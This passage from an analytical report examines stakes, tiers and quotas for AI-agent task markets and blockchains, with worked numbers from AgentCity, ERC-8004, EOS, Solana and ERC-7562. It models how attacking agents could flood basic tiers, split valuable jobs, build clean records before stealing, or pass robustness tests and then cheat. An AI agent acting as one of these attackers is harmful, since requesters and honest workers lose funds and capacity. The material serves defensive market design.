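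RLN counts messages, but one model call can use a hundred times as much compute as another. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, therefore add a maximum price to each call. The user deposits money once and receives numbered tickets, starting at zero. It can use ticket i only if

(i + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far

After each call, the provider refunds the difference between the maximum and the actual cost. If a user deposits $10 and the maximum is 50 cents, the user starts with 20 tickets. If every call actually costs 10 cents, the refunds let the user make 96 calls one after another. The remaining 40 cents can't cover the maximum for another call.

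No single call can cost more than the maximum, so nobody has to decide whether a request was unreasonably hard. A user who uses one ticket for two different requests reveals their key, as in the basic method, and anyone, including the provider, can then take the deposit.

Other breaches, such as asking a model for instructions to build a weapon, can't be proven mathematically. For these, Crapis and Buterin propose a separate stake that the provider can destroy but not keep, so that it can't profit from false accusations.

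The provider still measures the actual cost, and a commenter on the proposal noted that the provider could refund too little. An anonymous user couldn't dispute the refund without revealing its identity. The commenter suggested fixed prices for a few output sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The provider would then have nothing to misreport, but users would pay an estimated 20 to 40 per cent more because they would rarely use the full amount.

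Another commenter doubted that a service needs both payment and a stake to prevent spam. A provider that earns money on every request can add capacity, while a free service benefits from a stake because it has no price to limit demand. By this reasoning, stakes are most useful in a task market where an agent can use up other agents' resources without paying them, such as by posting a specification, submitting a bid or claiming a task. Paid work would need a stake against overuse only if the price might not cover the cost, as with the fixed-price model calls that Ling and colleagues studied.

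### AgentCity's stake for a $100,000 mission

The longest calculation of a stake for agent work is in an appendix to *AgentCity*. Ruan and Zhang consider a mission worth $100,000, in which one corrupt task could let an attacker take the full amount. Several agents perform or check the same work, and the market accepts a result if two out of three agree. The attacker wants the market to accept a subtly manipulated result.

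The calculation has four steps:

1. Each honest agent notices the manipulation with probability 0.5. If all three are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. With two honest agents it is 0.75. If two or more collude, they control the vote and the chance is zero.
2. Each agent is willing to collude with probability 0.12. The chance that none of the three colludes is therefore 0.681, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.279.
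3. The overall chance of detection is 0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75 = 0.805.
4. After detection, the market takes a third of the stake, which Ruan and Zhang enter as 0.33.

The required stake is then

s = $100,000 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000

or about 3.76 times the value of the mission. Without rounding, Ruan and Zhang get $376,259. This is the condition s > g ÷ p with an extra term, because the attacker loses only part of its stake. If the market took all of it, about $124,000 would be enough. Honest workers lock up the other $252,000 only because the market has promised not to take most of what it holds.

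Most of the inputs are assumptions. Ruan and Zhang say they didn't derive the willingness to collude from data. They start from a rate of 90 per cent in a market without stakes and assume that a registration stake of 1,000 units, worth about $2.50 at their prototype's prices, reduces it to 12 per cent. The $100,000 example still uses 12 per cent, although its registration stake is $10,000. They also assume that honest agents notice between 33 and 67 per cent of manipulations, that the attacker can take the full value, and that the market slashes a third.

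The result depends heavily on these choices:

| Change to the main case | Required stake |
|---|---|
| None | $376,259 |
| Honest agents notice 67% of manipulations | $334,690 |
| Honest agents notice 33% | $480,887 |
| Five agents instead of three | $324,293 |
| Honest agents all notice or miss the same things | $631,145 |
| Attacker is always one of the three agents | About $522,000 |
| 90% of agents are willing to collude | About $14.3 million |

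The last two rows apply Ruan and Zhang's formula to cases they don't calculate. In the first, the attacker is one of the three agents. The chance of detection falls from 0.805 to 0.58, because the main case includes a 68 per cent chance that none of the three is corrupt. The row on shared mistakes is also realistic, because agents built on the same model may well overlook the same problem. Tripling the stake to about $1.13 million, as Ruan and Zhang recommend to allow for errors in the estimates, would cover every case in the table except the last.

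An honest worker gets the stake back, so the stake costs it much less. Locking up $376,259 for a day costs about $52 at 5 per cent a year, or $103 at 10 per cent. The worker has to earn this on top of its computing costs, which Ruan and Zhang put at ten cents to a dollar per task. They warn that such stakes may favour well-funded operators.

The carrying cost is only about 0.1 per cent of the value at risk per day. For a $20 task, the same formula gives a stake of about $75, which costs two cents a day to carry. For a ten-cent task, it gives a stake of 38 cents, which costs about a hundredth of a cent a day. The transaction fees for locking and returning such a small stake could easily exceed the carrying cost, which is one reason to vary stakes by task.

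The stakes in the prototype are far too small for valuable work. The smallest, worth 38 cents, deters misconduct only when the gain is below about ten cents, though Ruan and Zhang describe their default values as illustrative. The default penalty for abandoning a task and missing its deadline is also low, at 50 units (about 12 cents), even though a missed deadline is among the easiest breaches to prove.

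### Future earnings as a second deposit

AgentCity's formula leaves out the future business a cheating agent loses, which Gatta and colleagues include. In their model, clients entrust more money to an agent as its reputation improves and its record grows longer. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money and starts again with almost no reputation. A better reputation therefore gives an agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal.

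Their baseline figures show how close the choice can be. Suppose clients entrust $100 to a well-established agent in each period. It can earn a fee of $6 or steal $70. Starting again costs $5, and the new identity attracts only $1 of business per period. If the agent values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today, and its reputation changes very slowly, its options are worth:

| | Work honestly | Steal and start again |
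|---|---|---|
| No stake | $60.00 | $65.54 |
| Stake of $8, with a carrying cost of 3% per period | $57.60 | $57.52 |

Without a stake, an agent that stays honest earns $6 in every period, which has a present value of $6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $60. It would do better by stealing, but an $8 stake is just enough to prevent that. An agent entrusted with less than about $45 per period would stay honest even without a stake, because starting again costs $5 however much it steals. In this example, the better an agent's reputation, the more tempting it is to steal.

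Patience changes the result. If the agent values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents, honest work is worth $120 and no stake is necessary. If it cares only about the current period, the stake must exceed about $61 (with the same 3 per cent carrying cost). In general, such an agent stays honest if

stake > (amount it can steal − fee − cost of starting again) ÷ (1 − carrying cost per dollar)

These stakes are much smaller than AgentCity's, which is 376 per cent of the value at risk. Part of the difference comes from future earnings, and part from Gatta and colleagues' assumption that an agent that steals always loses its full stake. The impatient agent's stake would have to rise from $61 to about $77 if a thief lost its stake only 80 per cent of the time, and to almost $3,000 if it lost it only 5 per cent of the time. Neither model gives a reliable figure for a real market, because nobody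 has measured how often such a market would detect a breach or how much agents value their future business.

### When a larger stake backfires

A stake also reduces the income from honest work, because the agent pays the carrying cost in every period. Suppose the market raises the stake by $100. An agent that steals loses the extra $100 once. An honest agent that values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents pays the extra carrying cost indefinitely:

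- At 2.5 per cent per period, the cost is $2.50 each time, with a present value of $50. The larger stake makes stealing less attractive.
- At 7.5 per cent, the cost is $7.50 each time, with a present value of $150. The larger stake can make stealing more attractive.

The reversal happens when the carrying cost per period exceeds the agent's discount rate for future income, and only for agents with enough business. Agents with little business also have to consider the stake they would need after starting again.

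Gatta and colleagues show that, in their model, a larger stake never makes stealing the better choice for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest, at least when reputation changes very slowly. It may still bring an agent closer to stealing. Their proof requires the fee to exceed the carrying cost. If it doesn't, honest work loses money and a larger stake could increase theft, a case they leave for future work.

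AgentCity's stakes could reach that point on long jobs. With a stake of 3.76 times the value at risk, a fee of 6 per cent of that value and a return of 10 per cent a year, the carrying cost exceeds the fee after about 58 days. For a one-day job, the carrying cost is less than 2 per cent of the fee.

A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues assume that better work costs more but improves the agent's reputation, which later brings in more business. The stake grows with the business, so the carrying cost takes part of the income from each new client. With a stake of 30 per cent and a carrying cost of 3 per cent per period, the agent keeps 5.1 cents of every 6-cent fee. Improving its reputation is then worth less, so the agent has less reason to spend money on good work. They prove that a larger stake never increases effort in this model and may reduce it,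 but don't estimate by how much. They advise setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent theft.

They also suggest reducing the carrying cost by investing the locked money and paying the return to the agent. This would help honest workers, but the carrying cost is the only cost of staking for an attacker that fills task slots without breaking a rule. If stakes earned a full market return, staking would cost that attacker nothing.

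## How can tiers keep basic tasks open and protect valuable ones?

A single stake can't suit every task. Suppose a market catches 80 per cent of breaches and a cheat keeps whatever it gained, even when caught. To deter cheating, the stake must exceed about 13 cents for a ten-cent task, $25 for a $20 task and $1,000 for an $800 task. If the market requires $25 for every task, a worker that steals $800 can expect to gain $780 after the risk of losing its stake. A worker that runs fifty ten-cent tasks at once has to lock up $1,250 to earn $5. With a $1,000 stake per task, it would have to lock up $50,000.

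Tiered staking avoids this by requiring a larger deposit for tasks that put more at risk. The market then has to decide which tier each task belongs in and stop attackers from doing valuable tasks under the rules for basic ones.

### What should decide a task's tier?

A task's price is easy to see but can be a poor guide to the harm a worker could do. An agent might charge $2 to place a $5,000 trade, where the value at risk, meaning the most that others could lose, is $5,000. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for managing the financial risk of agents, separates fee-only tasks from fund-involving ones. In a fee-only task, such as making slides or writing a report, the main risk is bad or missing work, and escrow covers it. In a fund-involving task, such as trading, the worker gets money or financial authority before anyone can check the outcome. Escrow protects only the fee, so the proposal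 adds an underwriter, which prices the risk, may demand collateral from the worker and promises to reimburse specified losses.

Reversibility matters because a much smaller stake is enough when the market can take back a cheat's gain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible tasks, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. They would let the market automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but would stop the work or call in a human if a critical task fails irreversibly.

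They also base access to tools on the stakes. For routine work, an agent could hold standing permissions based on a safety certificate, membership of an organisation or a good reputation. For work in healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only while the task lasts, sometimes after a human approves. An agent that hires a subcontractor could pass on only the permissions the subcontract requires.

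Resource use is a separate criterion from price, since a ten-cent task that allows 200 tool calls can exhaust a shared API. A market can assess resource use by the limit that the worker declares when it bids.

A task should go into the highest tier that any of these criteria calls for:

| Task | Price | What could go wrong | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a photograph | $0.05 | One wrong label | Basic |
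| Translate a software library | $20 | Faulty code, which tests can catch before use | Middle |
| Delete old customer records | $3 | Permanent loss of data | Top |
| Place a $5,000 trade | $2 | Loss of most of the money | Top |

The market can observe a task's price and the tools it requests. It usually relies on the requester to report the value at risk, and a requester that wants to avoid the cost of careful checking has a reason to understate it. Tool access is the hardest criterion to evade because whoever controls a tool can refuse workers from lower tiers.

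### A three-tier market

The following market has invented figures:

| | Basic | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk per task | Up to $0.10 | Up to $20 | Above $20, or any irreversible act or sensitive tool |
| Stake per task | None | $30 | 1.1 times the value at risk |
| Limit on workers | 10 tasks a day per account | One stake for each open task | One stake for each open task |
| Checking | Automated test, catches 90% of bad work | One verifier, catches 80% | Three verifiers, catch 95% |
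| Penalty for a worthless result | None | $1 of the stake | The cost of checking and delay |
| Penalty for proven cheating | Account closed | Whole stake | Whole stake |

Each tier has its own verifiers. All workers pay two cents in transaction fees per claim.

The basic tier can do without a stake only because its tasks are so small. A worker that submits bad work gets paid when the test misses it, so cheating pays if

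price × (1 − chance of detection) > cost of a claim

If claiming a task costs two cents and cheating is detected 90 per cent of the time, cheating becomes profitable when the task pays more than 20 cents. The ten-cent limit leaves some margin. If a relay service paid the fees, cheating would be profitable at any price, and the market would need to add a charge or use a better test.

Suppose an attacker has $1,000. It can waste resources by submitting worthless results, or it can cheat and try to keep the value that a task puts at risk. A worthless result costs others $0.05 in the basic tier, $1 in the middle tier, and $80 for a top-tier task with $800 at risk.

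| | Basic, one account | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the attacker can take | 10 a day | 33 at once | One, with an $880 stake |
| Loss to others from worthless results | $0.50 | $33 | $80 |
| Cost to the attacker | $0.20 | $33.66 | $80.02 |
| Amplification factor | 2.5 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Expected profit from cheating, per task | −1 cent | About −$4 | About −$36 |

In the basic tier, the attack is efficient but does little damage, because the quota stops it long before the attacker runs out of money. In the middle tier, the attacker can repeat the attack until it can no longer afford a stake, by which point it has caused about $950 of damage. In the top tier, an attacker that wants to ruin the $800 job expects to forfeit $836.

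Hostile requesters need a limit too. If a basic specification is short enough that reading it costs a tenth of a cent, fifty workers together lose five cents on a worthless one, and the factor is again 2.5.

The results depend on the detection rates. If the three verifiers caught 80 per cent of cheating instead of 95, stealing the $800 would earn the attacker $96 on average. The market could raise the stake to more than $1,000 or pay for better checking. It couldn't use the same checking for every task, because even a few dollars of checking would cost far more than a ten-cent task.

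### Flooding the basic tier

A quota per account does little against an attacker with many accounts. Suppose the basic tier offers 20,000 tasks a day and a new account costs five cents to open. An attacker with 2,000 accounts can claim every task by taking ten with each account. The attacker spends $100 on accounts and $400 on claims, while others lose $1,000. The quota adds only the $100 for accounts to the cost of the attack, and a budget of $1,000 covers two days.

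A smaller quota for newcomers works better. If a new account can claim only one task on its first day, the attacker needs 20,000 accounts and pays $1,400 to cause the same $1,000 loss, so the amplification factor falls from 2 to about 0.7. The quota should grow with accepted work rather than account age, because an attacker could open accounts in advance and wait. The small quota also limits honest newcomers, who can earn at most ten cents on their first day.

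Giving each tier its own pool of capacity, such as verifiers, limits how much an attack on one tier affects the others. When a result is rejected, the task goes back on the market and the next result must be checked too, so a flood of worthless results could double the work of the basic tier's verifiers. If all tiers shared the same verifiers, the $20 and $800 tasks would also have to wait.

The market can also divide the basic tier, for example by reserving half its tasks for accounts with at least 50 accepted tasks over 30 days. New accounts could then block only the other half. A patient attacker could prepare 1,000 accounts by doing 50,000 tasks honestly, and would be paid for that work. It could then also block the reserved half for a day before the market closed the accounts.

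The best solution would be a quota for each party instead of each account. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar limit for reviewers in the ERC-8004 reputation system. They traced which address first sent money to each reviewer. Shared funding linked 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base to suspected Sybil groups. A market could apply one quota to all accounts first funded by the same address.

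But shared funding doesn't prove common control. An exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers, and a platform may set up accounts for its users. Xiong and colleagues found one address, associated with the platform Nookplot, that received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. An attacker that knows the rule can also fund its accounts through separate routes.

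Pools protect established workers and valuable tasks, but honest newcomers still bear most of the harm from an attack. When nothing is known about new accounts, honest ones can't be told apart from an attacker's, so an attacker can always fill the capacity set aside for newcomers, however the pools are arranged.

### Splitting a valuable job

A requester could divide an $800 job into 8,000 tasks of ten cents each, so that nobody has to post a stake or pay for three verifiers. An attacker might need to corrupt only one piece, such as the part of a program that checks passwords. The attacker could claim that piece with a new account costing seven cents, including the fee, instead of posting an $880 stake for the whole job.

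The market can't treat every split job as suspicious. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing jobs until each piece is easy to check, and labeling 8,000 photographs naturally divides into 8,000 small tasks. The tier should depend on how much of the job a single bad piece could ruin, so a password check that could compromise a whole program should require a higher tier than a label that affects one photograph.

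AgentCity's formula contains such a factor. Ruan and Zhang assume that corrupting a low-risk task exposes 7.5 per cent of a mission's value and corrupting a high-risk task exposes all of it, so the low-risk stake is 7.5 per cent of the high-risk one. Under this rule, a low-risk piece of the $800 job would put $60 at risk and belong in the top tier, even if its price were only ten cents. Someone still has to estimate the percentage for each piece.

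Limits on total exposure help when the risks of small tasks add up. The market can add up the open tasks from the same requester or for the same project, and require stakes once the total passes $20. It can also limit the total value at risk across all the tasks a worker holds. Both limits fail if an attacker spreads the tasks across accounts that the market can't connect.

Whether a requester will cooperate depends on who would bear the loss. A requester that owns the program has good reason to say which pieces are critical. If a breach would mainly hurt its customers, it may prefer to save the cost of checking. A criminal requester will hide the connection between the pieces. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harmful intent may become visible only when someone combines the results, and each worker sees only its own piece.

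Controlling access to tools catches some of these cases. If a program needs access to a payment system, at least one piece of the job must include that access, and that piece belongs in the top tier whatever its price. But if every piece is harmless-looking text or code, the job may not need a sensitive tool until the requester has assembled the pieces.

### Building a clean record before a large breach

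In the worked market, a good record doesn't reduce the stake, so an attacker gains little by building one. Some proposals do offer a discount. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (2025), a design for coordinating large numbers of agents, sets the stake as

stake = base stake × task complexity × (1 − performance score)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success, speed and completion. With a base stake of $100 and a complexity of 10, an agent with a score of 0.12 would stake $880, and one with 0.95 would stake $50. A perfect score would reduce the stake to zero.

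This discount is worth much more to a thief than to an honest agent. If capital costs 5 per cent a year, staking $50 instead of $880 on a week-long job saves an honest agent about 80 cents. For a thief that takes $800 and has a 95 per cent chance of being caught, the discount turns an expected loss of $36 into an expected profit of about $750. It also helps honest agents that don't have $880, but it helps attackers in the same position too.

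An agent can also get a good record very cheaply. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. On ERC-8004, it may not have to work at all. Xiong and colleagues found that one additional top rating would raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. Leaving a rating cost a median of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each network came without proof of payment or a link to a task.

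A market can make the record harder to exploit by slowly raising the total value an agent may hold. If this limit starts at $20 and grows by 10 per cent for each week of honest work, it takes 39 weeks to reach $800. The delay gives verifiers time to discover earlier misconduct, but an attacker can build many records in parallel. Fifty accounts would have a combined limit of $40,000 after the same 39 weeks, and could all steal on the same day.

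The limit should also count only work relevant to the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so that a thousand good translations wouldn't entitle an agent to handle payments.

After a breach, the market needs to reset the agent's capacity completely. Gatta and colleagues' reputation model separates an agent's average score from the depth of its record. An agent that cheats and keeps its identity gets a bad rating but doesn't automatically lose that depth. If each new rating has a weight of 5 per cent, a single zero lowers a score of 0.95 only to about 0.90, so a market that relied on this score might let the agent straight back into the top tier.

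The safest rule is to let agents with good records hold more tasks, but never to reduce the stake for each task below what deters theft. Theft can still be profitable if the market underestimates the value at risk. An attacker could build a good record and wait for a task with $5,000 at risk and an $880 stake, and the record would make it more likely to get the job.

### Bonds and graduated authority

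Several published designs use tiers, but they differ in what a newcomer can do and what gives access to valuable work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) calls for more security as the value at risk rises, but it lets developers choose the trust model.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues require a bond only before an agent accepts high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool. They don't define high-consequence tasks in detail or say how large the bond should be. Covering negligence makes the bond useful against careless agents, but the overseer must then judge how much care an agent should have taken.

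Basic tasks need no bond in this design, but every agent needs a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it can enter the market. This would allow a quota for each owner and make flooding much harder, but it would exclude anyone who can't or won't identify themselves.

The design also has circuit breakers, which respond to danger signs such as a sudden rise in transactions. They range from higher charges or rate limits for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. An attacker might deliberately trigger the full pause, so the market should first try to contain a flood within the basic tier.

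*Intelligent AI Delegation* relies more on an agent's record. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. A newcomer can therefore start with small transactions without paying to enter. But trusted agents can steal more, and with less oversight they are also less likely to be caught. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring checks for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions, and by cancelling an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops.

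Tomašev and colleagues also worry that safety could become a luxury good if careful checking is expensive. They want a minimum level of reliability for all users, including those who can afford only the low-cost service. In a three-tier market, even a ten-cent task would get a basic test.

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes non-transferable tokens that serve as both identity and collateral. An agent would lock up tokens for high-risk work and lose some for misconduct. Chaffer also suggests that a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a delivery fleet while remaining liable for it. Leasing could let unqualified agents into a higher tier, and liability would deter this only if the certificate's owner had enough to lose.

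### Tiers earned by passing tests

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases an agent's access on three tests of its robustness. The first measures whether it follows instructions when the text is compressed, the second whether it resists invented facts, and the third whether it responds to new information in ethical dilemmas. Each score corresponds to a tier, and the agent gets the lowest of the three tiers. In the prototype, scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.65 put an agent in the bottom tier, because 0.25 is below the minimum of 0.30 for the second test.

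Baxi uses the lowest score instead of an average because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. The design also treats robustness as separate from general capability. Part of the evidence for this is the near-zero correlation (0.083) between model size and resistance to invented facts, but it comes from only nine models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Each tier has a ceiling on the total penalties an agent could owe across all its open contracts. This stops an agent from taking unlimited small contracts, but limits the real damage only if the penalties match the possible harm. Baxi also bans "tier laundering", in which a qualified agent passes work to an unqualified one. A subcontractor must have its own certificate for the task, and the agent that hired it remains liable. The rule covers recorded delegation, but it wouldn't catch a requester that splits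 a valuable job into separate basic tasks.

Certificates lose value over time. An agent's effective score is its test score multiplied by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the test and λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.01 per day, a score of 0.84 falls below a threshold of 0.80 after five days. The agent must then retake the test or drop a tier. Random audits, more frequent in higher tiers, are meant to catch agents that get worse between tests, and any change to the model cancels its certificate.

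These tests address unreliable agents better than hostile ones. An attacker can pass them honestly with a robust model and then instruct the model to cheat. The ceilings also apply to each agent separately, so a party with a thousand certified copies of an agent would have a thousand ceilings. The cost of testing might discourage this, but Baxi doesn't estimate it and leaves the details of collateral for later work.

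One of the paper's proofs also has a gap. A newcomer with below-average robustness lowers the market's overall safety, defined as average robustness weighted by each agent's exposure, but Baxi argues that overall safety can't fall as agents join. Suppose one agent has a robustness of 0.80 and an exposure of 10 units. If 1,000 newcomers join, each with a robustness of 0.30 and an exposure of 0.01 units, the average falls to 0.55. The ceiling on each newcomer still holds, but it doesn't protect an open market against large numbers of weak agents.

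ERC-8004 is only partly in use. Its identity and reputation registries are live, but as of May 2026 Xiong and colleagues had found no deployment of its Validation Registry, the part meant for high-stakes work, on the three networks they studied. The other tiered designs are still proposals without field trials. Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes of their market designs, Chaffer describes the token proposal as purely theoretical, and Baxi says simulations or pilots are still needed. The comprehension-gated design does have working demonstrations. ETHGlobal, which runs programming competitions, lists one on the 0G blockchain's test network, and *CGAE* (2026) is another competition entry, aimed at companies.

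*Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy (CGAE)*, by rb125, gives the most detailed results, from a prototype on Solana's test network. Above the bottom tier, ceilings range from 0.01 SOL (about $1.50 at the prototype's exchange rate) to 100 SOL (about $15,000). Agents in the bottom tier have a ceiling of zero, so this version has no open tier for untested agents.

Five agents took part in a 12-round run that used test scores computed in advance. No agent exceeded its ceiling, and the system blocked four attempts to bypass the rules. But the agent with the adversarial strategy qualified for the fourth of six tiers, with a ceiling of 1 SOL.

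rb125 presents the earnings as evidence that investing in robustness pays. An agent in the second-highest tier earned 0.220 SOL, while the only agent in the highest tier earned 0.100. The top agent completed just 20 per cent of its tasks, compared with 80 per cent for the other, so ability to do the work probably mattered more than the tier. With 22 verified tasks and no real money at stake, the run shows that the software can enforce its ceilings. It provides almost no evidence of how the tiers would hold up against attackers with something to gain.

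## What happened where access was tied to stake?

Four blockchain systems have rules that tie access to stake or wealth, and three of them adopted those rules after a flood of traffic or have faced one since. Under these rules, a sender's money only determines how much traffic the sender may submit or how soon the network handles it. Unlike with the stakes described so far, senders don't lose the money for flooding. A few new agent markets do make workers forfeit a deposit, but there is much less evidence about how well that works.

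### EOS: a share of capacity for every coin staked

Users of the EOS blockchain staked its coins to get processing time, called CPU, or rented CPU backed by other people's coins through an exchange called REX. When a block used less than 40 of its 200 milliseconds of processing time, users could exceed the share their stake entitled them to. Above that level, the network entered congestion mode and limited each account to its share. According to *EOS Hot Sauce*, a newsletter from EOS Nation, one of the companies that maintained the network, accounts had been getting 1,000 times their share in quiet weeks.

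The EIDOS token launched on 31 October 2019. Anyone who sent 0.0001 EOS to its contract got the EOS back along with some free EIDOS, which could soon be traded on exchanges. People could repeat this as often as their CPU allowed. *EOS enters congestion mode due to EIDOS airdrop*, a report for Coinbase by Yu, O'Grady and Kacherginsky, found that about 95 per cent of all transfers involved EIDOS. *An Empirical Analysis of EOS Blockchain* (2025) puts the token's share of all transactions at about 80 per cent.

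In four hours, the stake needed for a millisecond of CPU rose by about 100,000 per cent, or roughly a thousandfold. The loss of the 1,000-fold allowance would by itself explain a rise of that size. A user who had been sending ten transactions a day with the full allowance could send only one every 100 days in congestion mode, when they had only their own stake to rely on. Even Coinbase ran short and had to stake more coins to process its customers' transactions.

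Renting made it cheap to get a large share of the CPU. In September 2019, one EOS could rent the CPU of 4,500 staked EOS. That month a hacker exploiting a casino rented the CPU of 1.2 million EOS for about 300 EOS, or 0.025 per cent of the coins' value. A renter has no stake to lose and doesn't suffer if the attack lowers the coin's price. By 4 November borrowers had taken everything available, even though the rent had risen 29-fold. EOS Nation's *EOS Hot Sauce #29* puts the amount borrowed at about 80 million EOS. Lenders then had to queue to get their coins back as the 30-day loans expired.

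*Unravelling Token Ecosystem of EOSIO Blockchain* (2022) counts 23 billion EIDOS transfers and likens the event to a denial-of-service attack. It also cites a claim that the token was meant to expose flaws in how EOS allocated resources. Most participants probably just wanted the tokens. Yu and colleagues expected the congestion to last as long as EIDOS sold for more than the rent on the CPU. An attacker that breaks no rule must likewise weigh its gain against its carrying cost. *Understanding the Evolution of Blockchain Ecosystems* (2021) found that the remaining participants became more specialised, which would be expected if only those with cheap capacity could still profit.

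Every account got its share of CPU, as designed, but EOS reserved nothing for people with small stakes, and their shares were too small to use. Several apps began paying for their users' CPU, and the website Bloks.io offered three free transactions a day. The wallet TokenPocket sold 29 milliseconds of CPU for about 0.06 EOS, while getting that much by staking took about 290 EOS. These services let small users keep making transactions, but the users now depended on a company for access to an open network.

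A task market that allocated slots in proportion to stake would have the same weakness whenever someone could earn more by filling the slots than they paid to hold or rent the stake.

### Solana: separate pools for staked and unstaked senders

Solana reserves some capacity for senders without a stake. Its developers introduced the rule after an outage in April 2022, when bots competing to buy digital collectibles sent almost 6 million transactions per second. According to Triton One, which sells access to Solana, validators (the computers that maintain the ledger) couldn't distinguish this traffic from ordinary use. Their votes on new blocks failed to get through, and the network halted.

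Solana's developers first required senders to open connections that validators could identify and limit. They then gave each validator 2,000 connections for staked senders and 500 for everyone else, a system called stake-weighted quality of service. According to Solana's official guide, a validator with 1 per cent of the total stake may send up to 1 per cent of the data that reaches the leader, the validator currently producing blocks.

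A validator needs about 8,500 SOL to count as staked, or roughly $1.3 million at $150 per SOL, the exchange rate in rb125's prototype. A validator just below the threshold gets the same treatment as a sender with no stake.

The unstaked pool was easy to fill. Each internet address could open eight connections, so about 62 addresses could occupy all 500 connections. When the pool was full, a validator dropped an old connection to accept a new one. The dropped sender reconnected at once and displaced another sender, so senders spent much of their effort on reconnecting. Most of the capacity reserved for staked senders often sat unused, yet those senders were rate-limited even when the leader was almost idle.

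In 2026 the developers loosened these limits. They raised the number of unstaked connections from 500 to 2,000 without shrinking the staked pool, so an attacker now needs about 250 addresses to take up all the unstaked connections. Version 4.0 of the main software limits staked senders' rates only when traffic exceeds 95 per cent of the maximum, which is about 450,000 transactions per second. Traffic never reached that level during a three-week test on the live network. A further proposal would pause all unstaked traffic during congestion and check every 10 milliseconds whether it could resume.

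A pause of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a payment, but a task market can stay congested for hours because the work takes time. If the market paused unstaked agents whenever it was busy, an attacker could shut them out by keeping it busy. A market with separate verifiers for each tier, as in the three-tier design, would also have Solana's problem of idle capacity. The market could lend idle verifiers to the basic tier if each check was short enough for them to return quickly when needed.

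Operators can rent stake on Solana too. A validator can assign "virtual stake" to a computer that has none. The official guide suggests that validators could sell this access, but advises them to give it only to operators they trust. Validators have some reason to be careful, since a flood from a customer would use up capacity they could use themselves or sell to someone else. EOS's rental pool had no such check on who was borrowing.

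Triton One credits the system with keeping spam from bringing the network down. But the company has a commercial interest in staked access, and Solana introduced identifiable connections and priority fees in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from stake.

### ERC-7562: free basic operations and a stake for shared resources

Ethereum has rules for a problem very similar to that of a worker reading a worthless specification. Under account abstraction, a user's account is a small program that decides whether a transaction is valid. A separate program, called a paymaster, may cover the fee. A computer called a bundler collects these transactions, known as operations, and must run the account's program to find out whether the bundler will be paid. If an operation fails this check, the bundler has done the computation for nothing.

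Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues (2023), in *ERC-7562*, set different limits for participants with and without a stake:

| | Without a stake | With a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Operations one account may have waiting | 4 | No fixed limit |
| Waiting operations that may use the same paymaster | 10 at first, more with a good record | No fixed limit |
| Data that the check may use | Mainly data tied to the user's account | Also the staked contract's own data, and other contracts' data without changing it |

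The recommended stake is about $1,000, and the owner must wait a day to withdraw it. Contracts need a stake to access shared data because one change to that data can invalidate thousands of waiting operations after bundlers have checked them. An operation that depends only on its own account can't cause this much damage. The stake requirement therefore depends on how much harm a contract could do, as in a tiered task market, and basic users don't need a stake.

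An unstaked paymaster can also earn a higher limit:

operations allowed to wait = 10 + share included × number included

Here, an operation is "included" if it reached the blockchain and paid its fee. The count of included operations is capped at 10,000. If 900 of a paymaster's 1,000 operations were included, it may have 10 + 0.9 × 900 = 820 operations waiting.

Each bundler also tracks failures by counting the operations it has seen from each contract and the number included. It divides the first count by ten and subtracts the second. If the result exceeds 10, the contract may have only four operations waiting. If the result exceeds 50, the bundler bans the contract. A new contract whose operations all fail can therefore waste about 500 checks before a ban. Both counts shrink by a twenty-fourth every hour, so a hostile contract that stays just below the ban limit can waste about 21 checks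 an hour indefinitely.

A staked contract with a good record can have more operations fail before it is banned. By the same formula, 1,000 successful operations would allow about 9,500 failures, ignoring the hourly reduction. An attacker would first have to get those 1,000 operations onto the blockchain and pay for them.

The stake is never slashed. Alston and colleagues also found staked networks with no automated penalties. Weiss and colleagues explain that the stake only supports detection outside the blockchain and is meant to stop an attacker from immediately replacing a banned contract. With a one-day delay, a $1,000 stake allows about one new contract a day. An attacker that wanted 100 a day would need $100,000, but tying up that money would cost only $14 a day at 5 per cent a year, plus transaction fees.

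The rules therefore also make each failure expensive. To invalidate an operation, an attacker normally has to change stored data, which costs at least 5,000 gas. If a bundler can process 2,000 invalid operations per block, wasting all that capacity costs 10 million gas per block. Weiss and colleagues consider this prohibitive even without the other rules.

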